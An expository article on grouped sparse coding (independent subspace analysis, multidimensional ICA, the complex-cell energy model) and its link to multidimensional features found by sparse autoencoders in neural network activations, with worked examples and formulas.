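# Subspace, topographic and complex-valued sparse coding: multidimensional features in natural images and in network activations

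## The additive image model and the cells it leaves out

Sparse coding describes data as sums of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which an algorithm learns from the data. Vision researchers developed it in the 1990s, largely to explain why neurons early in the visual system respond to particular patterns. The basic version treats each pattern separately, using one number for how much of it an image contains. Some image structure does not fit this scheme. For example, describing an edge whose exact position varies takes at least two numbers, which mean little separately.

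Between 1999 and 2012, researchers proposed three kinds of model that group the numbers. Independent subspace analysis sorts them into small separate sets, topographic independent component analysis places them on a grid where neighbours tend to be active together, and complex-valued sparse coding pairs them as the amplitude and phase of a complex number. All three were inspired by complex cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex whose response to an edge of the right orientation barely changes when the edge shifts slightly. The same problem arose again between 2024 and 2026 in interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside an artificial neural network represent. Several research teams replaced dictionaries of single directions with dictionaries of small subspaces. Both lines of work start from the same additive formula.

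### Patches as sums

Take a small square of a greyscale photograph, say 16 pixels by 16, and write its 256 brightness values as a list. That list is a vector x, and the additive model (also "linear superposition model") writes it as

x = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₘsₘ

Each dictionary vector bᵢ is a small image that stays the same for all patches. Each coefficient sᵢ is the amount of bᵢ in a particular patch. A linear filter can recover the coefficient from the patch x. The filter is a list of weights wᵢ, one per pixel, and sᵢ = wᵢ·x is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights. If the dictionary has exactly as many vectors as the patch has dimensions, and none is a linear combination of the others, inverting the matrix of dictionary vectors gives the filters.

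The formula does not determine which dictionary to use. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, chose it by minimising an objective that adds the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction to a penalty on the coefficients. The penalty, such as the sum of their absolute values, is higher when activity is spread out. For example, coefficients of 1 and 1 have a penalty of 2, while 1.41 and 0, which have the same sum of squares, have a penalty of only 1.41. The algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise the objective for each patch, and adjusts the dictionary vectors to reduce its average over many patches.

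They trained 192 dictionary vectors on patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patch presentations, the great majority of the vectors were striped patterns, each confined to a small area and with a definite orientation and scale. The coefficients also became sparser. Compared with a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable of the same variance, a sparse coefficient stays closer to zero most of the time but occasionally takes larger values. Kurtosis, a common measure of sparseness that is sensitive to outliers, was 20 for the learned dictionary's coefficients and 7.0 for those of a random dictionary.

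Independent component analysis (ICA) learns nearly the same dictionary from a different starting point. It usually begins by whitening the data, which means applying a linear change of coordinates that makes them uncorrelated, with equal variance in every direction. Raw patches vary more in some directions than in others because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. The usual whitening method finds the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and divides the data's coordinate along each one by its standard deviation.

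Whitening gives the data equal variance in every direction, but it cannot determine a dictionary, because any rotation of white data is still white. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) explain this by counting equations in their textbook *Natural Image Statistics*. The covariances of n variables give n(n+1)/2 distinct equations, but a square dictionary has n² unknowns, so about half the needed equations are missing.

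ICA fills the gap by assuming that the coefficients are statistically independent, so that their joint probability density is the product of the individual densities, and that they are non-Gaussian. The second assumption is necessary because the density of whitened Gaussian data depends only on the length of x, so it is the same in every direction and contains no information about the right rotation. For sparse coefficients on whitened data, finding the most probable ICA dictionary amounts to finding the rotation with the sparsest filter outputs. As this equivalence suggests, Hyvärinen and colleagues again got localised, oriented patterns at various scales when they fitted ICA to 50,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

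### Simple cells, complex cells and the energy model

Those striped patterns attracted attention because they resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene that affects it, together with the map of where light excites or inhibits it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished simple cells from complex cells in 1962. According to *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (Hansard and Horaud, 2020), they classed a cell as simple if it had distinct excitatory and inhibitory zones that opposed each other, added up the light within each zone, and responded to any stimulus as its map predicted. They classed every other cell as complex.

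Researchers have since settled on a more positive description of complex cells, phase invariance. Phase is where the light and dark stripes of a pattern fall within the receptive field. A simple cell's receptive field is usually modelled as a Gabor function, a sine wave that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. Its parameters are phase, orientation, frequency, size and position. Simple cells are selective for all of these, except that some are not selective for size. Complex cells are selective for orientation and frequency but largely insensitive to phase. To tell the two types apart, physiologists usually drift a grating of stripes across the receptive field. A simple cell's firing rises and falls as each stripe passes, while a complex cell's stays fairly steady. They class a cell as complex if the amplitude of the fluctuation at the frequency at which the stripes pass is smaller than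 the mean response.

A typical complex cell's response hardly changes when the contrast of a patch is reversed, so that a white bar becomes a black one. No single linear filter can behave like this. Reversing the contrast turns the patch x into −x, and w·(−x) = −(w·x), so the output of a filter w changes sign unless it is zero.

The standard repair is the energy model, which Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, introduced for detecting movement and which vision researchers soon applied to complex cells. It uses two filters with the same orientation, frequency and position, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. For a grating of amplitude A and phase φ the two outputs are A cos φ and A sin φ. The model squares them and adds, and since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 the result is A² whatever the phase. ("Energy" refers to nothing more than the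 squaring.) With an amplitude of 2:

| Phase of the grating | First filter | Second filter | First filter squared | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.73 | 1.00 | 3 | 4 |
| 90° | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 4 |
| 120° | −1.00 | 1.73 | 1 | 4 |
| 210° | −1.73 | −1.00 | 3 | 4 |

The last row is the first with its contrast reversed. Squaring one filter's output would be enough to handle this reversal, since both rows give 3. Smaller shifts require both filters, because the first filter's squared output is zero at 90°.

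The grouped models treat the two outputs as a block, a set of coefficients that counts as one unit. The block norm, which is 2 in every row, is the square root of the energy and measures how strongly the striped feature is present. The angle is the within-block coordinate and identifies which version of the feature is present. An energy-model cell encodes only the norm, but the pair of coefficients also contains the phase, so a model that groups coefficients can keep it.

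The energy model is an idealised description of a complex cell's response and doesn't specify the wiring that produces it. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools many simple cells with a range of preferred phases. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) simulated such a cell with some irregularity in its inputs. Its response varied with phase but stayed above 80% of the maximum, which they consider closer to the behaviour of real cells than a constant response. The number of filters that feed a recorded complex cell has to be determined by experiment.

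Hansard and Horaud raise a more basic objection. Phase is a natural coordinate for parallel stripes, but it is unclear how a pair of filters a quarter cycle apart should represent a curved edge, and there is no agreed way to combine energy units across orientations and frequencies. On this view, the two-filter block looks like the simplest case of a grouped feature and a poor guide to other cases.

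### The dependence that whitening and ICA leave behind

Olshausen and Field ended their paper by asking whether the remaining statistical dependence in natural images might account for the more nonlinear neurons. The best-studied form of this dependence is energy correlation, in which two coefficients are uncorrelated but their squares are positively correlated (cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = 0 but cov(sᵢ², sⱼ²) > 0). The two coefficients tend to be large in magnitude at the same time, but the sign of one does not predict the sign of the other.

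Hyvärinen and colleagues use a shared "variance variable" to show how two coefficients can be uncorrelated while their squares are correlated. Let t₁ and t₂ be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and multiply both by a random number d that is independent of them, so that s₁ = d·t₁ and s₂ = d·t₂. The average of s₁s₂ is the average of d² times the averages of t₁ and t₂, which are both zero, so the coefficients are uncorrelated. The covariance of their squares equals the variance of d², which is positive unless d² is constant. For example, suppose d is 0 for half of all patches and √2 for the other half. Then d² is 0 or 2, its variance is 1, and s₁ and s₂ are both zero whenever d is 0.

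A conditional histogram shows the pattern. For each value of sⱼ on the horizontal axis, it plots the distribution of sᵢ as a vertical strip, rescaled so that rare values of sⱼ show up as clearly as common ones. If the coefficients were independent, all the strips would look alike. For filters applied to natural images, the strips are narrow where sⱼ is near zero and widen towards both ends, so the figure resembles a bow tie. Its centre line stays flat at zero because there is no ordinary correlation; the widening is the energy correlation. *Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) treats the widening and the energy correlation as alternative formulations of one dependence. *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments* (2022) reproduces the bow tie even with two filters of different orientation, and describes it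 as an empirical regularity of natural images.

Whitening cannot remove this dependence because it works only on variances and covariances, and here the covariance is already zero. ICA assumes that the coefficients in its model are independent, but the coefficients computed from real images need not be. True independence would require cov(f(sᵢ), g(sⱼ)) = 0 for every pair of functions f and g, and a linear transformation of n variables has only n² adjustable numbers to meet these infinitely many conditions. ICA therefore finds the least dependent coefficients that a linear transformation can produce. When Hyvärinen and colleagues checked the coefficients from their own ICA fit, the ordinary correlations were zero by construction, but the squares and the absolute values showed strong positive correlations.

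Some of the energy correlation comes from differences in overall brightness and contrast between patches. The light reaching the eye is the product of illumination and surface reflectance, so a brightly lit patch has larger coefficients than the same surface in shade. A patch of blue sky has coefficients near zero. Dividing each patch by its norm before fitting ICA removes much of this effect. When Hyvärinen and colleagues did this, they got very similar dictionary vectors, less sparse coefficients, and energy correlations that were smaller but still present. A brightness factor common to the whole patch correlates the energies of all the coefficients, so it gives no reason to put two particular coefficients in one block. Grouping requires some coefficients to be more strongly correlated in energy with each other than with the rest.

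For the quarter-cycle pair, phase invariance alone is not enough to produce such a tie. Suppose all phases are equally likely and independent of the amplitude A. The two coefficients are then uncorrelated, and the covariance of their squares, or energies, is E[A⁴]/8 − E[A²]²/4, where E denotes the average over patches. If the amplitude is 2 in every patch, the covariance is 2 − 4 = −2. It is negative because the total energy is fixed, so one energy can grow only if the other shrinks. If instead the grating appears with amplitude 2 in one patch out of ten and is absent from the others, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.04 = +0.16. The positive correlation comes from the feature being rare, because when the block norm is sparse, both coefficients are usually near zero together and occasionally active together.

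### The same formula inside a neural network

For each input, such as an image or a piece of text, an artificial neural network computes a vector of numbers at each layer, called an activation. The additive formula applies unchanged when an activation replaces the image patch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as the same mathematical template as classical sparse coding.

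The usual tool for learning the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. The encoder computes all the coefficients at once. In the form that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives, it is

s = ReLU(W(x − c) + a)

where W is a learned matrix, a and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as c + b₁s₁ + … + bₘsₘ. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, much as in 1996, although Olshausen and Field solved a separate minimisation for every patch where an SAE makes a single pass. The dictionary is usually far larger than the activation has dimensions, because many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have dimensions and use only a few at a time.

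*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs back to Olshausen and Field's program and identifies the assumption they inherited, that every feature is an isolated direction with one scalar for how active it is. The ReLU also prevents that scalar from being negative. Vision models use the same function to keep a simple cell's predicted firing rate from going negative, so they need two cells of opposite polarity to replace one signed filter. Similarly, an SAE dictionary that could represent the grating of the table has four vectors, b₁, −b₁, b₂ and −b₂. At 30° the active coefficients are 1.73 on b₁ and 1.00 on b₂, and at 120° they are 1.00 on −b₁ and 1.73 on b₂. The order of the dictionary is arbitrary, and neither the formula nor the penalty marks those four entries as parts of one feature.

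## When a feature is irreducibly multidimensional

A modeller can put any two coefficients in a block, so a block is weak evidence that a feature is multidimensional. Even dependence between the coefficients may only reflect a poor choice of axes. For example, if two independent sparse coefficients have the same distribution and variance one, the squares of their sum and difference have a covariance of 2(E[s⁴] − 3), where s is either coefficient. This is positive whenever the coefficients have a higher kurtosis than a Gaussian, so the sum and difference are dependent even though the data contain only two unrelated one-dimensional features. A test for an irreducibly multidimensional feature must therefore show that no permitted change of coordinates splits it into lower-dimensional features. Signal-processing researchers developed such a test between 1998 and 2012, and interpretability researchers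 proposed a different one in 2024.

### Vectors that no linear map takes apart

Jean-François Cardoso introduced multidimensional ICA in 1998. His example was a pregnant woman's electrocardiogram, which records both her heartbeat and the fetus's. He argued that the mother's heartbeat needed two coefficients and the fetus's only one. The usual physical explanation is that the heart acts like a rotating electric dipole, so its signal does not stay on a single line.

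Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, a thesis that Cardoso co-supervised, gives the model in exact form. The coefficients fall into groups. Those in different groups are independent, while those in the same group are dependent and no linear transform can make them independent. Write S₁ for the vector of coefficients in block 1, and B₁ for the matrix whose columns are that block's dictionary vectors. The additive formula becomes

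x = B₁S₁ + B₂S₂ + … + BₙSₙ

For any invertible matrix Z of the right size, B₁Z⁻¹ and ZS₁ have the same product as B₁ and S₁, so the data do not determine which axes to use inside the block. Lahat therefore treats the product B₁S₁ as the component. This product does not depend on Z, and projecting x onto the block's subspace along the other subspaces recovers it.

Cardoso did not prove that the subspaces themselves are unique. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), did so with the help of two definitions. A random vector Y is an independent component of X if some invertible matrix A gives X = A(Y, Z), where Y and Z are independent. A random vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension than itself. A general independent subspace analysis of X is then an invertible matrix W for which WX consists of irreducible vectors that are independent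 of one another. (The image model of the same name is a special case, with blocks of equal size and an explicit formula for the dependence inside them.)

Every random vector X has such a decomposition, because one can keep splitting blocks until none splits further. Theis proved that if X has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component, the decomposition is unique up to the order of blocks of equal size and the choice of axes inside each block. The blocks must be irreducible for this to hold, since otherwise one could merge two of them into a larger block that was still independent of the rest.

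Gaussian data need separate treatment, as in ordinary ICA. Theis collects everything Gaussian into a single part, which is unique as a whole but has no preferred axes. The 2006 paper only sketches the proof. Harold Gutch and Theis returned to it in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007). *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026) uses their 2012 version of the theorem to prove identifiability for a family of skewed distributions.

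*Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that if the coefficients in every block are whitened, meaning uncorrelated with variance one, any change of axes inside a block must be a rotation or reflection (an orthogonal transformation). Rotations and reflections preserve length, so the data determine the block norm. For a quarter-cycle pair, the data determine the phase only up to a choice of zero point and positive direction.

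Ordinary ICA has no correct axes to find inside such a block. Theis mixed a two-dimensional irreducible vector with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard ICA algorithms over 100 trials. None recovered the original mixing matrix in any trial, although two found the subspaces. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006), prove that one can run ICA first and then sort its output into blocks if each block is elliptically symmetric, or is two-dimensional and has a distribution unchanged by a 90° rotation. The quarter-cycle pair meets both conditions. This two-step approach can still reduce accuracy, and Lahat proves that it is suboptimal for methods that separate signals by their variances and correlations alone.

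### Separable features and mixtures

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, needed a definition that suited the activations of language models. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a vector f to each input in some subset of the inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. Let p be the distribution of f over the inputs on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c turn it into two parts, (a, b) = Rf + c, that meet at least one of these conditions:

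- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

Here δ(b) is a distribution with all its probability at b = 0, and the two terms of the mixture cannot overlap. In two dimensions, a fraction w of the points in a mixture lie exactly on a line and the rest lie off it.

Separability is meant to exclude features that often occur together but describe different things. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of place names as an example, though real place names would meet the condition only roughly because land is not spread evenly over the globe. The mixture condition covers alternatives such as breeds of dog, where each breed has its own axis and the other axes are zero when a text mentions one breed.

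Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the team measures how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is zero for independent variables and grows with how much one reveals about the other. The ε-mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit into a narrow strip:

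M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all v and c

The vector v sets the direction of the strip, c sets its position, and ε sets its width relative to the typical distance of the points from the strip's centre line. A good candidate for irreducibility has a high S and a low M. For a two-dimensional feature, the team estimated S by trying 1,000 angles and counting points in a 40-by-40 grid, and found M by gradient descent with ε = 0.1. In higher dimensions, they averaged the scores over several planes of neighbouring principal components. They set no cut-off for either index, so the scores rank candidates but don't classify them as reducible or irreducible.

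Theis's theorem assumes an invertible matrix, so it does not apply when there are more coefficients than dimensions, as there probably are in a language model. Engels and colleagues instead suppose that each activation is the sum of a few irreducible features from a very long list, and that the features' subspaces are nearly orthogonal. They derive bounds on how many such subspaces fit into a space of given dimension, but these bounds do not show that the list is unique.

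*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a uniqueness theorem for one-dimensional features. It applies to dictionaries in which each input uses at most K vectors with non-negative coefficients, and no combination of up to 2K vectors comes close to cancelling. If the inputs are varied enough, any other dictionary of this kind that reproduces every activation must either be the same one in a different order or be less economical. But these assumptions exclude the quarter-cycle pair. Suppose one input has activation x and another has −x. Each is a non-negative sum of at most K dictionary vectors, so adding the two sums gives a combination of at most 2K vectors that cancels exactly.

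### Five test distributions

Simple distributions in the plane show where the two definitions agree. In the table, the independent coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, which is sparse and has a sharp peak at zero. For the alternating axes, exactly one coefficient is nonzero, each with equal probability, and its value varies continuously. The sparse circular pair is the grating of amplitude 2 that appears in one patch out of ten, with every phase equally likely. The indices S (in bits) and M (at ε = 0.1) are exact for these distributions.

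| Distribution | No invertible map splits it (Cardoso, Theis) | Neither separable nor a mixture (Engels) | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sparse coefficients | Reducible | Reducible: separable | 0 | 0.13 |
| Isotropic Gaussian | Reducible | Reducible: separable | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two axes, one active at a time | Irreducible | Reducible: mixture | 1 | Over 0.5 |
| Uniform circle | Irreducible | Irreducible | Infinite | 0.22 |
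| Sparse circular pair, when active | Irreducible | Irreducible | Infinite | 0.22 |

The circle is irreducible because no choice of axes makes its coordinates independent. Independent coordinates are uncorrelated, and since the circle has equal variance in every direction, its coordinates are uncorrelated only along perpendicular axes. Rotations are therefore the only maps to check. Every rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, and a distribution with this symmetry has independent coordinates only if it is Gaussian, a classical result that goes back to Maxwell. The circle is not Gaussian, and the same argument covers the sparse pair. S is infinite for the circle because one coordinate of a point determines the other up to its sign, although an estimate from a 40-by-40 grid is finite.

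The circle also has a higher mixture index than the two separable distributions, because a strip just inside its edge runs almost parallel to the curve and contains 22% of the circle. A low M is therefore weak evidence of irreducibility unless S is also high.

The two definitions classify the alternating axes differently. If two coordinates are independent, every combination of their values must be possible, but here the points occupy only two crossing lines. An invertible map can change the angle between the lines but cannot fill in the missing combinations, so the pair is irreducible in Theis's sense. Engels and colleagues count it as two mutually exclusive features. Their definition seems better for choosing a dictionary, because a dictionary with one vector per axis describes each input with a single coefficient. Theis's definition would put a hundred mutually exclusive dog breeds into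 one hundred-dimensional block.

The definitions also disagree when the coefficients are independent but their dictionary vectors are not at right angles. Suppose that f = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are unit vectors 60° apart and the coefficients are independent, with the Laplace distribution in the table. An invertible matrix recovers s₁ and s₂, so the feature is reducible under Theis's definition. The 2024 definition allows only rotations, and the only orthogonal axes that give uncorrelated parts are b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂. Those parts are proportional to s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, which are dependent. The feature is not a mixture either, so under the 2024 definition two unrelated coefficients count as one irreducible feature. Whitening the data first would prevent this, but the team's procedure only centres and rescales it.

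The 2024 definition also depends on what counts as active. Over all patches, 90% of the points of the sparse circular pair sit at the origin, which is enough to satisfy the mixture condition and raises M from 0.22 to 0.90. Engels and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the inputs on which the feature is inactive. But leaving them out can make independent coefficients dependent. If two coefficients are each nonzero in 10% of inputs, independently, then both are nonzero in 5% of the inputs that activate at least one of them. If they were independent within that subset, both would be nonzero in 28% of it. The pair is therefore no longer separable. It does satisfy the mixture formula, since 47% of the remaining points lie on each axis, but it does not fit the team's verbal description of the formula, in which the two parts can never be active together.

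Energy correlation does not show whether a pair is irreducible. At a fixed amplitude, the quarter-cycle pair is irreducible whether the grating is rare or always present, but its energies are positively correlated only when the grating is rare. A method that looks only for positive energy correlation would miss the feature when it is always present.

### Correlated features, curves and convenient subspaces

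Two features can be correlated without forming an irreducible multidimensional feature. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then s₁ and s₁ + s₂ are correlated, but subtracting the first from the second recovers s₂. Correlation between the strengths of two features is harder to remove. For example, if a shared brightness factor that varies between patches multiplies two independent Gaussian coefficients, their joint distribution is circularly symmetric but no longer Gaussian. The pair is then irreducible under both definitions, even if the two coefficients respond to quite different patterns.

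Hyvärinen and colleagues found that energy correlations in natural images remained after they divided out each patch's norm. The exact decomposition of a whole patch may well be trivial, with a single irreducible block that contains everything, an outcome Theis allows for. A practical method therefore needs a weaker criterion, such as stronger dependence within blocks than between them.

Curvature is separate from irreducibility. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of coordinates needed to move along a curved set from the dimension of the flat space that contains it. A circle, for instance, needs one coordinate but lies in a two-dimensional plane. A curved set can still be reducible. For example, the points (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β), with α and β independent, form a curved surface in four dimensions that splits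 into two circles. An irreducible feature also doesn't have to lie on a curve, since a pair of coordinates with a random phase and a continuously varying amplitude can fill a disc.

Isolated points are a further complication, which matters for the circles of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in language models. Seven equally likely points at the corners of a heptagon do not form a curve, and a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. The distribution is therefore strictly a mixture, so the case for treating such a circle as one feature depends on the graded indices.

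A subspace can also be a convenient summary without being an irreducible feature. The two leading principal components of a data set always span a plane, even if the data along them are independent. Lahat, for example, chose a dimension for convenience when separating the early universe's radiation from our own galaxy's emission in sky maps. The number of dimensions had to be large enough to hold most of the galactic emission's energy and small enough to keep the calculation manageable. It need not match the number of physical processes that produce the emission, and no single value was correct.

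### The same coefficients on different data

Both definitions apply to a distribution of inputs, so changing the data can change whether a feature is irreducible, even if the dictionary stays the same. If an image collection contains gratings only at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, one coefficient of the quarter-cycle pair is zero for each grating, and the previously irreducible pair becomes a mixture. If every grating has a phase of 45°, the points lie on a single line and one coefficient is enough.

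Pooling data can create an irreducible feature, even though the individual photographs stay the same. Suppose two coefficients are independent Gaussians, both with variance 1 in overcast photographs and variance 4 in sunlit ones. The pair is separable within either set. In an equal mix of the two sets, the coefficients are still uncorrelated, but their squares have a covariance of 2.25, and no rotation makes the coefficients independent.

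Peng and colleagues point out a similar limit for one-dimensional features. If two of them always occur together in a data set, a dictionary trained on that data set cannot separate them. Finding a block is therefore evidence about the network and its inputs together, so it is reasonable to check the block on a second data set.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues give an alternative definition based on whether the network uses the parts of a feature together. They start from a subspace that carries everything relevant to a task, meaning that if the part of an activation in that subspace is replaced with the corresponding part from another prompt, the network gives the other prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular subspaces that also have this property, and if the rest of the network can process their contributions separately and add the outputs at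 the end without changing the answer. This addresses a weakness of their main definition, which considers only the statistics of activations. But it requires a task and a fixed set of prompts, and they chose the statistical definition so they could search for features without specifying either in advance.

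## Independent subspace analysis

Cardoso's *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (1998) does not specify the density within each block. To fit such a model to photographs, one can either sort the output of ordinary ICA into blocks, or choose a density for the blocks and estimate everything together. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) argue in *Independent Component Analysis* that sorting makes sense only if the individual coefficients are well defined and accurately estimated, and that modelling a joint density in several dimensions is potentially very difficult. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) simplifies the second approach by using the same simple density for every block. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) used ISA to explain the invariances of complex cells in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*.

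### A density that depends only on the norm

The other ingredient of ISA is the principle of invariant-feature subspaces, which comes from Kohonen (1996), in *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*. An ordinary linear feature is a single pattern. Kohonen's features are subspaces, and the strength of a feature is the squared length of the input's projection onto its subspace. For m filters of length one at right angles to each other, this is

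F(x) = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + … + (wₘ·x)²

With two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, F is the output of the energy model. It also measures how well the subspace fits the input, because the squared distance from x to the nearest pattern in the subspace is ‖x‖² − F(x). For example, if ‖x‖² is 30 and the two filter outputs are 3 and 4, then F is 25 and the squared distance is 5. The invariance arises because F stays the same when the input moves within the subspace without changing its length.

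Kohonen's principle defines the strength of a feature, and multidimensional ICA supplies a probability model with an unspecified density. Hyvärinen and Hoyer joined them by assuming that the density of a block depends only on the block norm, so that it is spherically symmetric. Their choice for images was

log p(S) = −α‖S‖ + β

Here S is the vector of the block's coefficients, α sets the scale, and β makes the density integrate to one. For a single coefficient, this is the Laplace distribution. For two coefficients with variance one, α is √3 and the density is (3/(2π))·exp(−√3‖S‖). (The textbook *Natural Image Statistics* prints the constant as 2/(3π), apparently a slip.) Hyvärinen and colleagues calculate that these two coefficients are uncorrelated but their squares have a covariance of 2/3, so the density implies energy correlation.

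Under this density, the norm of S is independent of its direction, and all directions are equally likely. For a quarter-cycle pair, this means every phase is equally probable at every amplitude. Like the circle in the previous section, the density is rotationally symmetric but not Gaussian, so every block is irreducible by construction, whatever the images contain. A good fit to the data is evidence for irreducible features, but the model would contain irreducible blocks even if it fit poorly.

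Multiplying independent Gaussian coefficients of equal variance by a shared variance variable also gives a density of this kind. ISA in effect gives each block its own variance variable, whereas changes in lighting act more like a single variable for the whole patch. In later experiments, Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore divided each patch by its norm before fitting ISA, to make the energy correlation specific to particular groups clearer.

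### The likelihood on whitened patches

Let z be a whitened patch. The model has one filter wᵢ for each dimension of z, and each filter has output sᵢ = wᵢ·z. The researcher divides the filters into blocks before learning starts. With blocks of four, filters 1 to 4 form the first block, filters 5 to 8 the second, and so on. Learning changes the filters, but each one stays in its block.

Since the blocks are independent, the log-density of all the coefficients is a sum over blocks. The log-density of the patch has one more term, log|det W|, where W is the matrix whose rows are the filters. It corrects for the change in volume between patches and coefficients. Over T patches, the log-likelihood is

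log L = −α Σₜ Σₖ ‖Sₖ(t)‖ + T·log|det W| + constant

where Sₖ(t) is the vector of coefficients of block k in patch t. The first term alone would reward shrinking every filter to zero, and the determinant prevents this. After whitening, a simple constraint can do the same job. Whitened patches have the identity matrix I as their covariance, and one can give the coefficients the same covariance, because a linear change of axes inside each block removes any correlation there and rescales the variances. If z = Bs, where the columns of B are the dictionary vectors, then

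I = E[zzᵀ] = B·E[ssᵀ]·Bᵀ = BBᵀ

B is therefore an orthogonal matrix, and its inverse W is its transpose. The filters have length one, are at right angles to each other and equal the dictionary vectors in the whitened coordinates. The determinant of W is 1 or −1, so the term log|det W| is zero. Fitting ISA then means finding the orthonormal filters that minimize the total of the block norms. The orthogonality constraint also stops the filters in a block from converging on the same pattern.

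A smaller total norm means sparser norms. Each coefficient has variance one, so the mean squared norm of a four-dimensional block is always 4. The average norm is 2 if every patch has norm 2, but only 1 if a quarter of the patches have norm 4 and the rest have norm zero. ICA optimizes filters for sparse outputs, while ISA optimizes subspaces for sparse norms and does not penalize the coefficients within them separately.

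### What a block costs

With four filters in two blocks of two, a patch might have two active coefficients, with values 3 and 4. If they share a block, the block norms are 5 and 0, which add 5 to the total. If they are in different blocks, the norms are 3 and 4, which add 7. Over many patches, the total is lower when filters that tend to be active together share a block, so a model can end up with related filters in each block even though the block labels are arbitrary.

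Comparing one block of two coefficients with two blocks of one requires the full densities, because α and β depend on block size. The table gives the penalty and the natural log of the density at three points the same distance from zero, with all coefficients scaled to variance one.

| Coefficients | Penalty, one block | Penalty, two blocks | Log-density, one block | Log-density, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
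| 3 and 4 | 5 | 7 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| −0.71 and 4.95 | 5 | 5.66 | −9.4 | −8.7 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | −9.4 | −7.8 |

The joint block fits better than separate blocks when both coefficients are large, but worse when only one is. So data in which two features rarely occur together favour ICA over ISA, even though the last row has the same penalty in both columns.

Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso, or the ℓ₂,₁ norm. It takes the square root of the sum of squared coefficients within each block, then adds the results across blocks. In *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) give each block a positive weight, which ISA sets to the same value for all blocks. They point out that when each block has only one coefficient, the penalty becomes the sum of absolute values used in ordinary sparse coding. With larger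 blocks, the penalty favors having few active blocks but doesn't encourage zeros within an active block.

When the data are noisy, the coefficients are chosen to minimise half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of block norms. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives a closed-form solution for an orthogonal dictionary. If the norm ‖S‖ of a block of filter outputs is below λ, the whole block is set to zero. Otherwise, it is multiplied by 1 − λ/‖S‖. With λ = 3, outputs of 3 and 4 become 1.2 and 1.6, and the angle of the pair stays at 53°. The ordinary penalty reduces each output separately by 3, which gives 0 and 1 and changes the angle to 90°. For a pair of filters a quarter cycle apart, the block penalty therefore shrinks the amplitude and preserves the phase, while the ordinary penalty also distorts the phase.

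ISA itself has no such thresholding step. Its basis is complete and its model has no noise, so the coefficients are the filter outputs and are almost never exactly zero. The penalty affects only which filters the algorithm learns.

The three rows of the table also describe the same point in different axes, since a rotation turns (3, 4) into (−0.71, 4.95) or (5, 0). The penalty for separate coefficients changes with the rotation, so ICA can use it to find the best axes. The block penalty and the block density stay constant, so ISA determines each subspace but not the filters that span it. A 160-dimensional orthogonal matrix has 12,720 free parameters. With 40 blocks of four, 240 of these (six per block) do not affect the likelihood.

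A picture of the four filters in a block thus shows one arbitrary set among many. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore plotted random linear combinations of four filters learned as a single block. The combinations were further instances of the same feature, so the invariance belonged to the whole subspace.

### The learning rule

The filters can be learned by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. For one whitened patch z, the derivative of −α‖S‖ with respect to filter i gives the update

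Δwᵢ ∝ −(sᵢ/‖S‖)·z

where S is the block that contains the filter. After each step, the algorithm makes the filters orthonormal again. Near ‖S‖ = 0 the rule is unstable, and a slightly smoothed square root in the penalty avoids the problem.

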